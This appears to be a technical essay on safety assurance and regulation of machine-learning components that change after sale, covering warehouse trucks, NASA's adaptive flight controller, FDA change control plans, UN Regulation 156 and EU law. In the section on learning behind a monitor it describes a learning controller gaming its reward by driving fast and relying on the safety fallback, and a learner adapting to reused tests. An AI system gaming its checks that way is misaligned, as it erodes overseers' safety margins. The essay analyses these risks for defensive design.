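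TR 5469 recommends diversity in the development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensing. A second network from another team might have different weaknesses, but it would still depend on the same light, and both teams' training data may have included few pictures of kneeling people. A laser scanner provides its own light and measures distance. It does not have to recognise a person, because the truck should stop for anything solid in its path. The scanner also has weaknesses, such as very dark surfaces or a person leaning into the aisle above the beam, but these are mostly unrelated to the detector's.

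The manufacturer could use a commercially available laser scanner certified for SIL 2 to trigger the stop independently of the detector. The certificate would cover only objects of a stated size and reflectivity, so the manufacturer would still have to show that people in the warehouse meet those conditions. The detector could then slow the truck early when a person approaches, so that it makes fewer hard stops. Monthly updates to the detector would no longer affect the main safety claim, as long as the detector could not switch off the scanner or raise the truck's speed limit.

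### NASA's self-adjusting flight control

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with a neural network that kept learning during flight. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the project. The network was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft without identifying the damage.

A controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces. When the aircraft did not respond as the pilot commanded, the network added corrections for roll, pitch and yaw. Each correction was a weighted sum of terms built from sensor readings and commands. The adaptation was bounded because only the weights adapted. They changed faster when the error was larger, and another term in the learning rule restrained their growth.

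The engineers set dead zones so that the network would ignore small errors, and they limited the size of its weights. They also defined a permitted flight range, including altitudes from 15,000 to 35,000 feet. Outside that range, the system returned to the conventional flight controls.

These limits were not enough. The network ran on a single computer without a backup, and in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) considered what would happen if the network suddenly sent an extreme command and kept sending it. In a simulation, the acceleration limit disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In another simulated fault, the limit never triggered.

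They therefore added a *floating limiter*, which allows fast changes within a narrow window around the current command. The window itself can move only slowly. If the command pushes against the edge of the window, the limiter slows the command and stops the network from learning. If this continues for a fraction of a second, the conventional controls take over. With the limiter, the acceleration in the same simulation peaked at about 2.3 g.

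To test the limiter, the engineers simulated an extreme command at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They generally did not fly manoeuvres in which the simulated load exceeded 80% of the design limit. They began flight tests without failures, then introduced mild simulated failures and gradually made them worse. Ladkin quotes two researchers who describe Monte Carlo simulation (many runs under randomly varied conditions) as the usual way to verify such controllers.

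The safety limits worked better than the learning did. Bomben and colleagues report no needless disconnections in normal flying, and only a few when pilots flew aggressively. The network helped somewhat when the simulated failure made the aircraft less stable. With a frozen tail surface, the network reduced some unwanted movements but made the aircraft more prone to oscillations in pitch, in which the pilot's corrections keep making the movement worse. Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, noted an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the network's, which tests of the network alone would not have revealed.

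The project is good evidence that engineers can contain a learning controller, but weaker evidence that they can do so when the damage is unknown. The floating limiter's settings depended on the type and size of the failure, which the engineers had chosen. Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that this much tuning contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. The damage was also simulated in software, so the pilots could return to the conventional controls of an intact aircraft. After real damage, those controls might not be a safe fallback.

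### Learning behind a monitor

A monitor can make trial-and-error learning less dangerous. Nesti and colleagues say one benefit of their architecture is that a network can be fine-tuned on the real machine. The truck could experiment inside the recoverable region to learn how late it can brake, while the baseline controller brakes at the boundary. Imrie and colleagues mention shielding as one technique for safe exploration, along with training in a simulator first and penalising violations during learning.

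These techniques protect people only as well as the monitor works, and learning can change how often the monitor has to act. Suppose the fallback fails once in every 10,000 times the truck needs it. If the truck needs it once every 1,000 hours, there will be an average of one dangerous failure every 10 million hours. But a speed controller rewarded for every pallet delivered may learn to drive fast and rely on the fallback to brake. If the truck then needs the fallback once an hour, the rate rises to one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours with the same monitor.

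The manufacturer can penalise each intervention during learning, but the penalty may not outweigh the reward for extra pallets. A fixed limit is safer, such as making the truck stop learning and return to its last approved settings after three interventions in a day. Under TR 5469, the controller still could not learn in use unless its limits were tight enough to qualify for usage level D. The EU's Machinery Regulation has its own requirements for self-evolving machines.

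### When a monitor is not enough

Unlike the truck, an insulin pump has no simple safe state, because the wearer needs insulin and switching the pump off is safe only for a while. The fallback for such a product has to keep the product working, perhaps with fixed settings, and may need nearly as much evidence as the component it replaces.

Dangerous omissions are also hard to catch. A maximum dose limit prevents an overdose but not a dose that is too small. The truck's detector has the same problem, because its most dangerous error is failing to detect a person. An output limit has nothing to block in that case, so the monitor needs independent information about whether somebody is there.

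False stops may well be the most common practical obstacle. At ten frames a second, the truck processes 36 million frames in 1,000 hours, and the detector dangerously misses one person in that time. A monitor with one false alarm per million frames would stop the truck needlessly 36 times for every dangerous miss. Each truck would make 180 such stops a year, and the fleet 90,000. Some would throw a load off the forks or surprise the driver of a forklift behind. Requiring alarms in several successive frames reduces false stops but also delays necessary ones. If the stops become too frequent, a warehouse manager may ask a technician to make the monitor less sensitive, and the detection rate in the safety case would then no longer apply.

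## Approving changes to medical devices and vehicle software

A technician who makes the truck's monitor less sensitive changes a safety function without anyone's approval. Under US law, by contrast, a medical device manufacturer generally has to send a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for a decision before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that this can delay improvements.

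The delay matters most for products that are updated often. FDA aims to decide on the most common type of submission within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. A company that retrained its model every month would have about three versions under review at once, each building on one that FDA had not yet cleared.

### How a change control plan alters the default

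Most AI devices reach the American market through a *510(k)* submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on sale. High-risk devices need *premarket approval* instead, and any later change that affects their safety or effectiveness also needs approval, even if the effect is not significant. A third route, *De Novo*, is for new kinds of device that have no predicate and do not need premarket approval.

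On all three routes, the manufacturer can include a change control plan in its submission. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. FDA first proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022, Congress gave it an explicit legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, although FDA had already accepted some plans before then, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

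FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued as final guidance in December 2024, gives the details. The version reissued on 18 August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three-part structure. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The manufacturer must follow its plan, however, because a significant change that departs from it can make the device illegal to sell, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

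Section 515C also prevents a chain of comparisons in which each device is slightly worse than the last. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version FDA originally authorised, not one the manufacturer has since changed under the plan. A changed version can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a later submission.

### The three parts of a plan

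The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients already within the approved use. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

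The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance. If a new version fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. FDA added an exception to the final text that lets the manufacturer repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, such as a broken test computer (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

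Tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, so that small declines don't add up. Suppose a device originally detects 95% of cases, and each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the last. After ten updates, the detection rate could fall to 85% without a failed test. Applying the same one-point limit to the comparison with the original would keep the rate at 94% or higher.

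The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, because changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together. For example, a heart monitor's battery might support a larger neural network or more frequent signal analysis, but not both.

### A sample plan for a heart monitor

The following plan is for a hypothetical device, a patch that adults wear on the chest for 14 days. A frozen neural network on its chip checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The original version detects the condition in 95% of wearers who have it.

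| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the network to reduce false alarms, at most four times a year |
| Not permitted | Detect other rhythms, predict episodes before they start, or monitor children |
| Release | An engineer approves each version; all monitors get the same one |
| Test data | Recordings from 2,000 adults with the condition and 2,000 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data; cardiologists label them, and the developers have no access |
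| Pass threshold for false alarms | At least 20% fewer than the original |
| Pass threshold for detection | The 95% confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 1 percentage point against the original and the last version, or 3 points in any listed patient group |
| Hardware check | The battery still lasts 14 days with the new version |
| Rollback | Each monitor stores the previous version and returns to it if confirmed misses exceed a set limit |
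| Notice to users | Release note and new instructions before installation, with current performance figures |
| Impact assessment | Fewer needless clinic visits, but a risk of missing short episodes; the test recordings therefore include many short ones |

FDA's example of a hospital patient monitor uses a similar pass criterion, which requires the retrained model to raise fewer false alarms and keep its detection performance within a fixed margin. In the example, the model also turns out to predict a patient's deterioration before it begins, but the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

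Suppose the heart monitor's new version detects 44 patients whom the original missed and misses 40 whom the original detected. It is then 0.2 percentage points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 points worse to 1.1 points better, so it passes the one-point margin. With only 200 patients, of whom four were newly detected and four newly missed, the interval would run from 2.8 points worse to 2.8 points better, and the version would fail even though it performed as well as the original.

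The 40 newly missed patients are negative flips. A plan has a rule for how many are acceptable, unlike the change procedure in IEC 61508. The manufacturer sets the rule before anyone has seen the result, when there is less temptation to adjust it. The separate limit for patient groups matters because all 40 could be people with pacemakers.

FDA added rollback to its guidance late, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). FDA includes it only as a question for manufacturers to consider. Rollback is harder for an embedded product than for a web service because the device needs enough memory for two versions of the neural network, and a monitor that has lost contact with its phone won't receive the command to return to the earlier version.

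### Automatic changes and changes that differ between devices

A plan has to specify whether software or a person will implement each change, and whether the change will be the same on every device. FDA will consider any combination, including software that implements its own changes, which FDA equates with continuous learning in its guidance. For these automatic changes, FDA suggests that manufacturers limit what can change and discuss their plans with the agency before submitting them. If changes will differ between hospitals or patients, manufacturers should explain in the plan which local conditions justify the difference.

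This is more permissive than TR 5469, which rules out learning in use for anything that can affect a safety function. But King & Spalding doubt that the guidance fully supports continuous learning, mainly because each change still needs full design controls, including verification and validation of the entire device. A manufacturer would have to automate this work, possibly with extra software inside the device.

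If 10,000 heart monitors each retrained themselves overnight, the manufacturer would need to complete 10,000 validations by morning. Each monitor would also need correct labels for its wearer's heartbeats, and no cardiologist would be on hand to provide them.

More realistically, each monitor might adjust only its alarm threshold, say between 0.45 and 0.55, to suit its wearer. The manufacturer can test the whole range on the 2,000 recordings before sale and show that detection stays within the margin at every setting, so no overnight validation is needed. Such a monitor might not even need a plan, because FDA would already have authorised the adjustment rule as part of the device. The same presumably applies to Insulet's insulin pump, which recalculates each wearer's baseline rate by a fixed method.

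### What the public record leaves out

By June 2026, FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after sale. That total does not show how many have a change control plan. FDA names the plan in a device's authorisation letter, and the guidance recommends describing it in the public summary, so a reliable count depends on how consistently manufacturers and reviewers record it. *AEGIS* also notes that AI devices on the market are generally locked, meaning their models stay the same until the manufacturer makes a controlled change.

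*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The manufacturer made the update under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one in each subgroup. A plan can therefore work for a substantial model update, though Fibresolve helps doctors interpret data and doesn't control a machine.

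The FDA recommends that a device's public summary cover the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn about changes. But manufacturers can withhold trade secrets, so an outsider may learn that a retrained model must pass a test but not how the test works or what result counts as passing.

The bigger gap comes when the manufacturer makes a change under the plan, because it files no new submission and the FDA makes no new decision. The company keeps the test results in its own records. Users should get updated labelling with a summary of current performance, but researchers who rely on the original FDA summary may be studying a version that nobody uses anymore. It would help if manufacturers had to publish a short entry for every change, with the date, the test results and the number of failed attempts.

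### Recalls and the unfinished lifecycle guidance

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, August 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

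These figures do not show that the AI caused the problems, since a recall can result from a faulty cable or an ordinary software bug. They also cover AI devices in general, so they can't show whether change control plans make recalls more or less likely. Still, the early recalls suggest that the first year of use reveals faults that the original review missed. Under a plan, manufacturers can release new versions without further FDA review, which makes it more important to monitor devices in use.

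Recalls also miss gradual losses of performance. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's adverse event database cannot capture them because they are not reportable events. If drift reduces the heart monitor's detection rate from 95% to 90%, the additional missed patients may look like isolated cases or never be noticed. The guidance lets a manufacturer name observed drift as a trigger for retraining, but this works only if someone observes the drift.

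In January 2025, FDA published a broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA had made the final version a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The year before, FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put it on the B-list of documents to publish if resources allowed. Baumhardt thinks this guidance should have come before the one on change control plans, because much of that guidance's advice on data and model development applies to AI devices whether or not their manufacturers plan to change them.

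Other countries are also adopting such plans. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for plans that cover changes to medical device software. Al-Faruque reports that some countries may allow minor changes to the plan itself without reauthorisation, whereas the FDA generally expects a new submission. A manufacturer could therefore have different permissions for the same update in different countries. The EU's AI Act has its own exception for changes defined in advance, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes.

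### IEC 62304 and the work behind each change

A change control plan can remove the need for a submission, but the manufacturer still has to do the engineering work. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires the manufacturer to analyse how each change would affect the released software and anything connected to it, approve the request, and repeat the relevant development steps. The manufacturer also checks whether the change creates new hazards or weakens existing protections, then tests the software and releases it as a new version. The amount of work depends on the software's safety class, which ranges from A, where failure can't injure anyone, to C, where it could kill or seriously injure someone.

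For a retrained network, this has the same weakness as the impact analysis in IEC 61508, because nobody can tell in advance which behaviour has changed. IEC 62304 also does not specify how many recordings to test or how much loss of detection to accept, so the change control plan has to set those numbers.

Since 2 February 2026, FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*). FDA can refuse to approve a plan for updating a high-risk device if the factory's quality system falls short. This seems right, because the manufacturer largely checks its own updates after authorisation.

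### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation No. 156

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations approve vehicle types before sale, but they treat later software changes differently from FDA. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its *software update management system*, the procedures it uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. The authority assesses these procedures in advance rather than a list of future changes.

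The manufacturer has to determine whether each update affects a system that an authority has approved. It checks whether the update could alter any parameter that defined the approved system or demonstrated its compliance, and whether the update adds or changes functions that were not there at approval. The manufacturer also has to consider effects on other systems needed for safe driving. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer contacts the authority, which may accept the change, extend the approval, or ask for further tests. Otherwise the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update.

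An identifier called the RXSWIN links the software to the approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Automatic emergency braking in cars falls under Regulation No. 152, so its identifier is R152SWIN. The identifier covers all the software relevant to that approval, even if the software runs on several computers in the car. An inspector can read the identifier from the vehicle, or compare the installed software versions with the manufacturer's declaration, and check the result against the records.

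Suppose a carmaker retrains the network that recognises pedestrians for emergency braking. The braking force and speed range do not change, and the car still stops for the dummy in every approval test. The carmaker might conclude that the approval is unaffected. The software identifier, R152SWIN, then stays the same, because it has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same R152SWIN could therefore run different networks, and one could be worse at recognising a person kneeling beside a parked car.

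The carmaker's internal register should still distinguish the two networks, and its safety procedures should catch the loss. But the test for whether an update affects approval works best when engineers can describe the change with a few parameters, such as a braking threshold, and they cannot describe a retrained network that way. Approval authorities should ask carmakers to treat every retraining of an approved safety function as potentially relevant to approval and to compare the two versions on difficult cases.

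Regulation No. 156 also requires the vehicle to protect updates against tampering. Before an over-the-air update runs, the driver must be told about it, including its purpose and any changes to the car's functions. If installation fails, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This is narrower than the rollback in the heart monitor's plan, because it does not cover an update that installs correctly but leaves the car recognising fewer pedestrians.

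ISO 24089, published in 2023, describes the engineering work in more detail. It sets requirements for the company, the individual project, the servers that distribute updates, the vehicle, the update package, and the campaign that delivers it. For example, the company has to work out which vehicles should get a package and whether it is compatible with their hardware and current software. This check is useful when some owners have skipped earlier updates. The standard covers delivering the right software safely, but it does not set a pass threshold for a retrained neural network.

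### Self-certification in the United States

The United States does not approve vehicle types before sale. Carmakers certify that each vehicle they make meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks by testing vehicles already on the market and investigating complaints. Software updates need no prior approval either, but the manufacturer must not knowingly disable equipment that a safety standard requires, and it must report and fix safety defects. Fixing a safety defect counts as a recall even when the fix is sent over the air.

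In October 2020, Tesla began giving selected drivers test software that could let cars roll slowly through some all-way stops, which traffic law forbids. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with another update. An authority that had to approve the software before release would probably have noticed the feature, since it was an intended function rather than a hidden error.

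Self-certification also allows quick repairs. In October 2021, a Tesla update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking in some cars. The company recalled 11,704 vehicles, and nearly all of them had the corrected software within a week. If a regulator had needed 90 days to review the correction, Tesla would have had to restore the old version or switch those features off in the meantime.

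| | FDA without a plan | FDA with a plan | UN Regulation No. 156 | US vehicle rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority examines before release | The changed device | The planned changes and their tests | The update procedures, and any approval that the update affects | Nothing |
| Who decides on an individual release | FDA | Manufacturer, using agreed criteria | Manufacturer, or the authority if an approval is affected | Manufacturer |
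| Main weakness for retrained models | Slow | Tests may omit the behaviour that gets worse | Manufacturer may wrongly judge the approval unaffected | The public may meet the fault first |

None of these systems applies to the warehouse truck, but an FDA-style plan would suit its monthly updates best. The manufacturer could agree with its assessor on the test images, the acceptable losses in performance and the old conditions each version must still handle. The assessor would then review the plan once instead of reviewing a new detector every month.

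### Which changes a plan can cover

A plan is only as good as its tests. The heart monitor misses one patient in 20, so its errors are common enough to measure, but the miss rate claimed in the truck's safety case is at most one in ten million. Suppose that, among 10,000 people in the test images, a new detector finds 50 that the old one missed and misses 30 that the old one found. The new detector is better by 0.02 to 0.38 percentage points with 95% confidence and would pass any reasonable comparison, but the test provides almost no evidence about errors as rare as one in ten million. The plan would be far more convincing for a truck that also had the independent laser scanner.

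Within that limit, a plan works very well for manufacturer updates and suits some bounded adaptation, but not changes that nobody can describe in advance. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

A plan that specifies only the tests an update must pass, and not the new behaviour, would let the truck learn anything overnight as long as the morning's version passed. Fixed tests measure only what their designers thought of. If each test image contains only one person, for instance, the tests would not reveal that a truck has learned to follow people it has already detected.

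Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a barely unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing. If the truck produces a new version of that quality every night and the results are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one passes within 30 nights. Reusing test images makes the results less independent, but it lets the learning process adapt to the test. FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep developers from learning too much about reused test data. For open-ended learning, manufacturers would need a steady supply of new, correctly labelled data.

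If the heart monitor sent difficult recordings to another company's remote model, the manufacturer could describe and test a planned move to the next version. But it could not follow its protocol if the supplier changed the model without notice, so the plan would need a contract that gives the manufacturer time to test each replacement.

Medical devices with generative AI strain this approach further. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that their outputs can vary and evolve. On 18 August 2026, FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about these devices (FDA, 2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* stresses that the paper changes no policy. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This exchange could be reasonable for a device that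 drafts a report for a doctor to check. It would be much harder to defend for an insulin pump, because monitoring might record the harm only after the patient has received the dose.

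## European product law for AI that changes after sale

The European Union has no general equivalent of the FDA's change control plan, but its AI Act and Machinery Regulation both exempt many changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer planned them before sale. The AI Act applies directly to AI in medical devices such as the heart monitor, while the warehouse truck falls almost entirely under the Machinery Regulation.

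Before selling either product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, declares that the product meets the law, and attaches the CE marking. Riskier products need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess them.

### How the AI Act reaches a physical product

Most of the AI Act's duties concern *high-risk* AI. AI in a physical product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by a product law listed in the Act's Annex I, or is such a product itself, and if that law requires an outside assessment. The manufacturer must then meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

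Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. AI in these products has to meet the AI Act's requirements directly, but the manufacturer follows the product law's assessment procedure, which then also covers the AI requirements. Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft and trains. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to these products, and lawmakers are supposed to write corresponding requirements into the product laws.

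*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several of these rules on 27 July 2026.

| Subject | Before | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component | "Safety function" had no definition | The AI's purpose must be to prevent or reduce risk, or its failure must endanger people or property |
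| Machinery | Section A | Section B, with AI requirements to follow in the Machinery Regulation |
| Standards | AI standards had to be consistent with product standards | The Commission must also request standards that help manufacturers meet both laws together |

The new definition of a safety component excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The truck's detector is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions, but the software that forecasts pallet orders is not.

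The route optimiser is harder to classify. Its shortcut past the packing tables pushes the stop function over its SIL 2 limit, but the optimiser has not failed or malfunctioned, because it found a faster route as intended. Its manufacturer could therefore argue that it is not a safety component, even though TR 5469 would restrict it because of its indirect effect on safety.

### When a change needs a new assessment

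The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the heart monitor would not qualify if the manufacturer had described the retraining and had it assessed before sale. A new function that predicts episodes before they start would qualify because it changes the monitor's intended purpose.

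Article 43 of the AI Act adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Because this includes changes to performance, a manufacturer that documents only "monthly retraining" has left out how well the retrained system will work. A limit on lost detections, like the one in the heart monitor's plan, would supply that information.

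The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines "substantial modification" differently. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either added protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

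This definition mainly suits modifications by customers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) explains that owners often modify machines to add functions or improve performance, and that the old Machinery Directive did not deal with the result. For example, if a warehouse raises the truck's top speed from 2 to 3 metres per second, the truck needs to recognise an approaching person about 6 metres away instead of 3.7. If that requires a longer-range scanner connected to the stop function, the warehouse has made a substantial modification and takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

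A retraining that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, even if it increases risk by making the detector miss more kneeling workers. An unplanned retraining might not qualify either, since the remedy could be to restore the old version instead of adding a protective device.

The Machinery Regulation still requires the manufacturer to take protective measures that aim to eliminate risk throughout a machine's lifetime, which is defined to include digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees. A manufacturer that plans monthly updates should therefore consider their risks before sale. If it later has reason to believe that its trucks do not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them.

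| Change | AI Act, for the heart monitor | Machinery Regulation, for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | No new assessment, because the system has not changed; monitoring has to detect it | No new assessment; the manufacturer must act once it has reason to suspect non-compliance |
| Update | No new assessment if the initial one covered it | Not a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned it |
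| Bounded adaptation | Exempt if the documentation covers the changes and the resulting performance | Possible if no permitted setting can create a hazardous situation |
| Open-ended learning | Cannot use the exemption, because nobody can describe the result in advance | Very hard to justify for a safety function |
| Supplier change | New assessment if it is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Substantial only if it also requires the added protection described above |

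The AI Act helps somewhat with supplier changes by requiring a written agreement in which the supplier of an AI model commits to providing the information, technical access and assistance that the product's provider needs to comply. This provision does not specify a notice period for new versions, so the heart monitor's manufacturer would have to negotiate one.

If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a type and model before the high-risk rules start in August 2028, it can keep selling that type without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. This avoids a sudden halt in sales but gives the manufacturer a reason to postpone improvements. For example, switching to a larger neural network that catches more short episodes might make all the requirements apply.

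### Feedback loops and monitoring after sale

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The Act sets no numerical limit. For example, a truck that labels its own training images learns to keep missing the same things. The provider could counter this by using labels from an independent scanner or having people check a random sample.

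Providers also need a *post-market monitoring system* to collect and review experience with their products and find out when they need to take corrective action. This is the AI Act's main protection against drift. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Most drift would go unreported under the separate duty to report serious incidents, because an incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as death or serious harm to health. If a detector misses a person who then steps out of the way in time, the miss is not reportable. Monitoring therefore also needs to track leading indicators such as late detections.

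These duties will apply to machinery indirectly, through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers given by a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

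The list omits Article 43, which exempts changes determined in advance, and Article 25, which requires agreements with suppliers. The delegated acts may well require truck manufacturers to document planned changes, since technical documentation is on the list. But whether a change needs a new assessment would still depend on the Machinery Regulation's own definition.

### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

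The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body must also assess such systems when they are built into a machine, but it assesses only the system, not the whole machine. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the truck's frozen detector needs an outside assessment.

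Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks the wording covers networks that have finished training, because their behaviour evolved during training and can be unpredictable even if their parameters no longer change. *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, from the Danish Technological Institute (DTI), describes a similar working definition, which covers training both before and during use. DTI has a certification body that examines machinery. In a presentation, the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) takes the opposite view and excludes systems that have finished training. Testing companies can earn money from the broad reading and manufacturers can save money with the narrow one, so the wording itself is worth examining.

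The narrow reading fits the words better, because a frozen detector does not evolve, let alone by itself. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation also refers to the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour during a machine's life, and to settings that a machine changes during its "learning phase". Recital 12 describes machines that can learn to perform new actions (European Union, 2023). The AI Act, by contrast, defines AI systems as ones that "may" adapt after deployment, so lawmakers knew how to include systems that do not adapt.

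The broad reading fits the purpose better. DTI gives data dependency, opacity and autonomy as the reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network is as data-dependent and opaque as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading would also leave the category almost empty, because standards mostly exclude learning in use from safety functions. This second argument is weaker than it looks, since lawmakers may have wanted to regulate such products before they became common.

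The narrow reading seems more likely to persuade a court that starts from the text, but a cautious manufacturer would still ask a notified body before selling the truck. The answer also affects whether the detector needs to be built into the truck or bought separately.

| Product | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector built into the truck | Notified body for the detector | Manufacturer's own assessment |
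| Frozen detector sold separately | Notified body | Own assessment only if suitable harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Detector that learns in use | Notified body | Notified body |

The second row is there because the Machinery Regulation separately lists protective devices that detect people. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that gives a presumption of compliance once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. If no harmonised standard covers the detector's AI, a separate detector needs assessment by a notified body even on the narrow reading. The same network might avoid outside assessment if the truck's manufacturer developed it in-house, although failing to detect a person would be just as dangerous.

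### The truck with a frozen detector

Some requirements apply to the truck regardless of what "self-evolving" means. The manufacturer must define the limits of the stop function in its risk assessment. The truck must also prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. A warehouse technician should therefore not be able to make the runtime monitor less sensitive from an ordinary service menu.

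The truck must be able to identify its installed safety software at any time and must keep a record of interventions and uploaded safety-software versions for five years after each upload. With monthly releases, the record would cover about 60 versions. It would at least show which detector was running when an accident happened, including on trucks whose owners had postponed updates.

A self-evolving system must also record data about its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, but the Machinery Regulation does not specify which data are necessary. At ten frames a second, a truck that runs for 5,000 hours a year processes 180 million frames. Storing a 16-byte record of each frame's score and time would take about 3 gigabytes, while storing a 100-kilobyte image of each frame would take 18 terabytes. A score of 0.31 shows that the detector raised no alarm, but without the image,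 an investigator cannot tell whether somebody was kneeling in the aisle.

The records may also be less useful for detecting drift than they seem, because their stated purpose is exclusively to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. A manufacturer that wants to analyse the same data for routine monitoring should probably arrange this separately with its customers.

### The truck that learns in use

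If the truck retrains its detector every night, the manufacturer must involve a notified body under either reading of "self-evolving". The manufacturer's initial risk assessment must also include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the truck's behaviour. One such hazard is that the detector might get worse at recognising kneeling workers.

The truck must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. This requirement allows some learning but nearly rules it out for the nightly detector, because the manufacturer would have to show that no possible retraining could make the detector dangerously worse, or install a check that reliably rejects every dangerous version. The single brightness correction is much easier to defend because engineers can test its whole range before sale.

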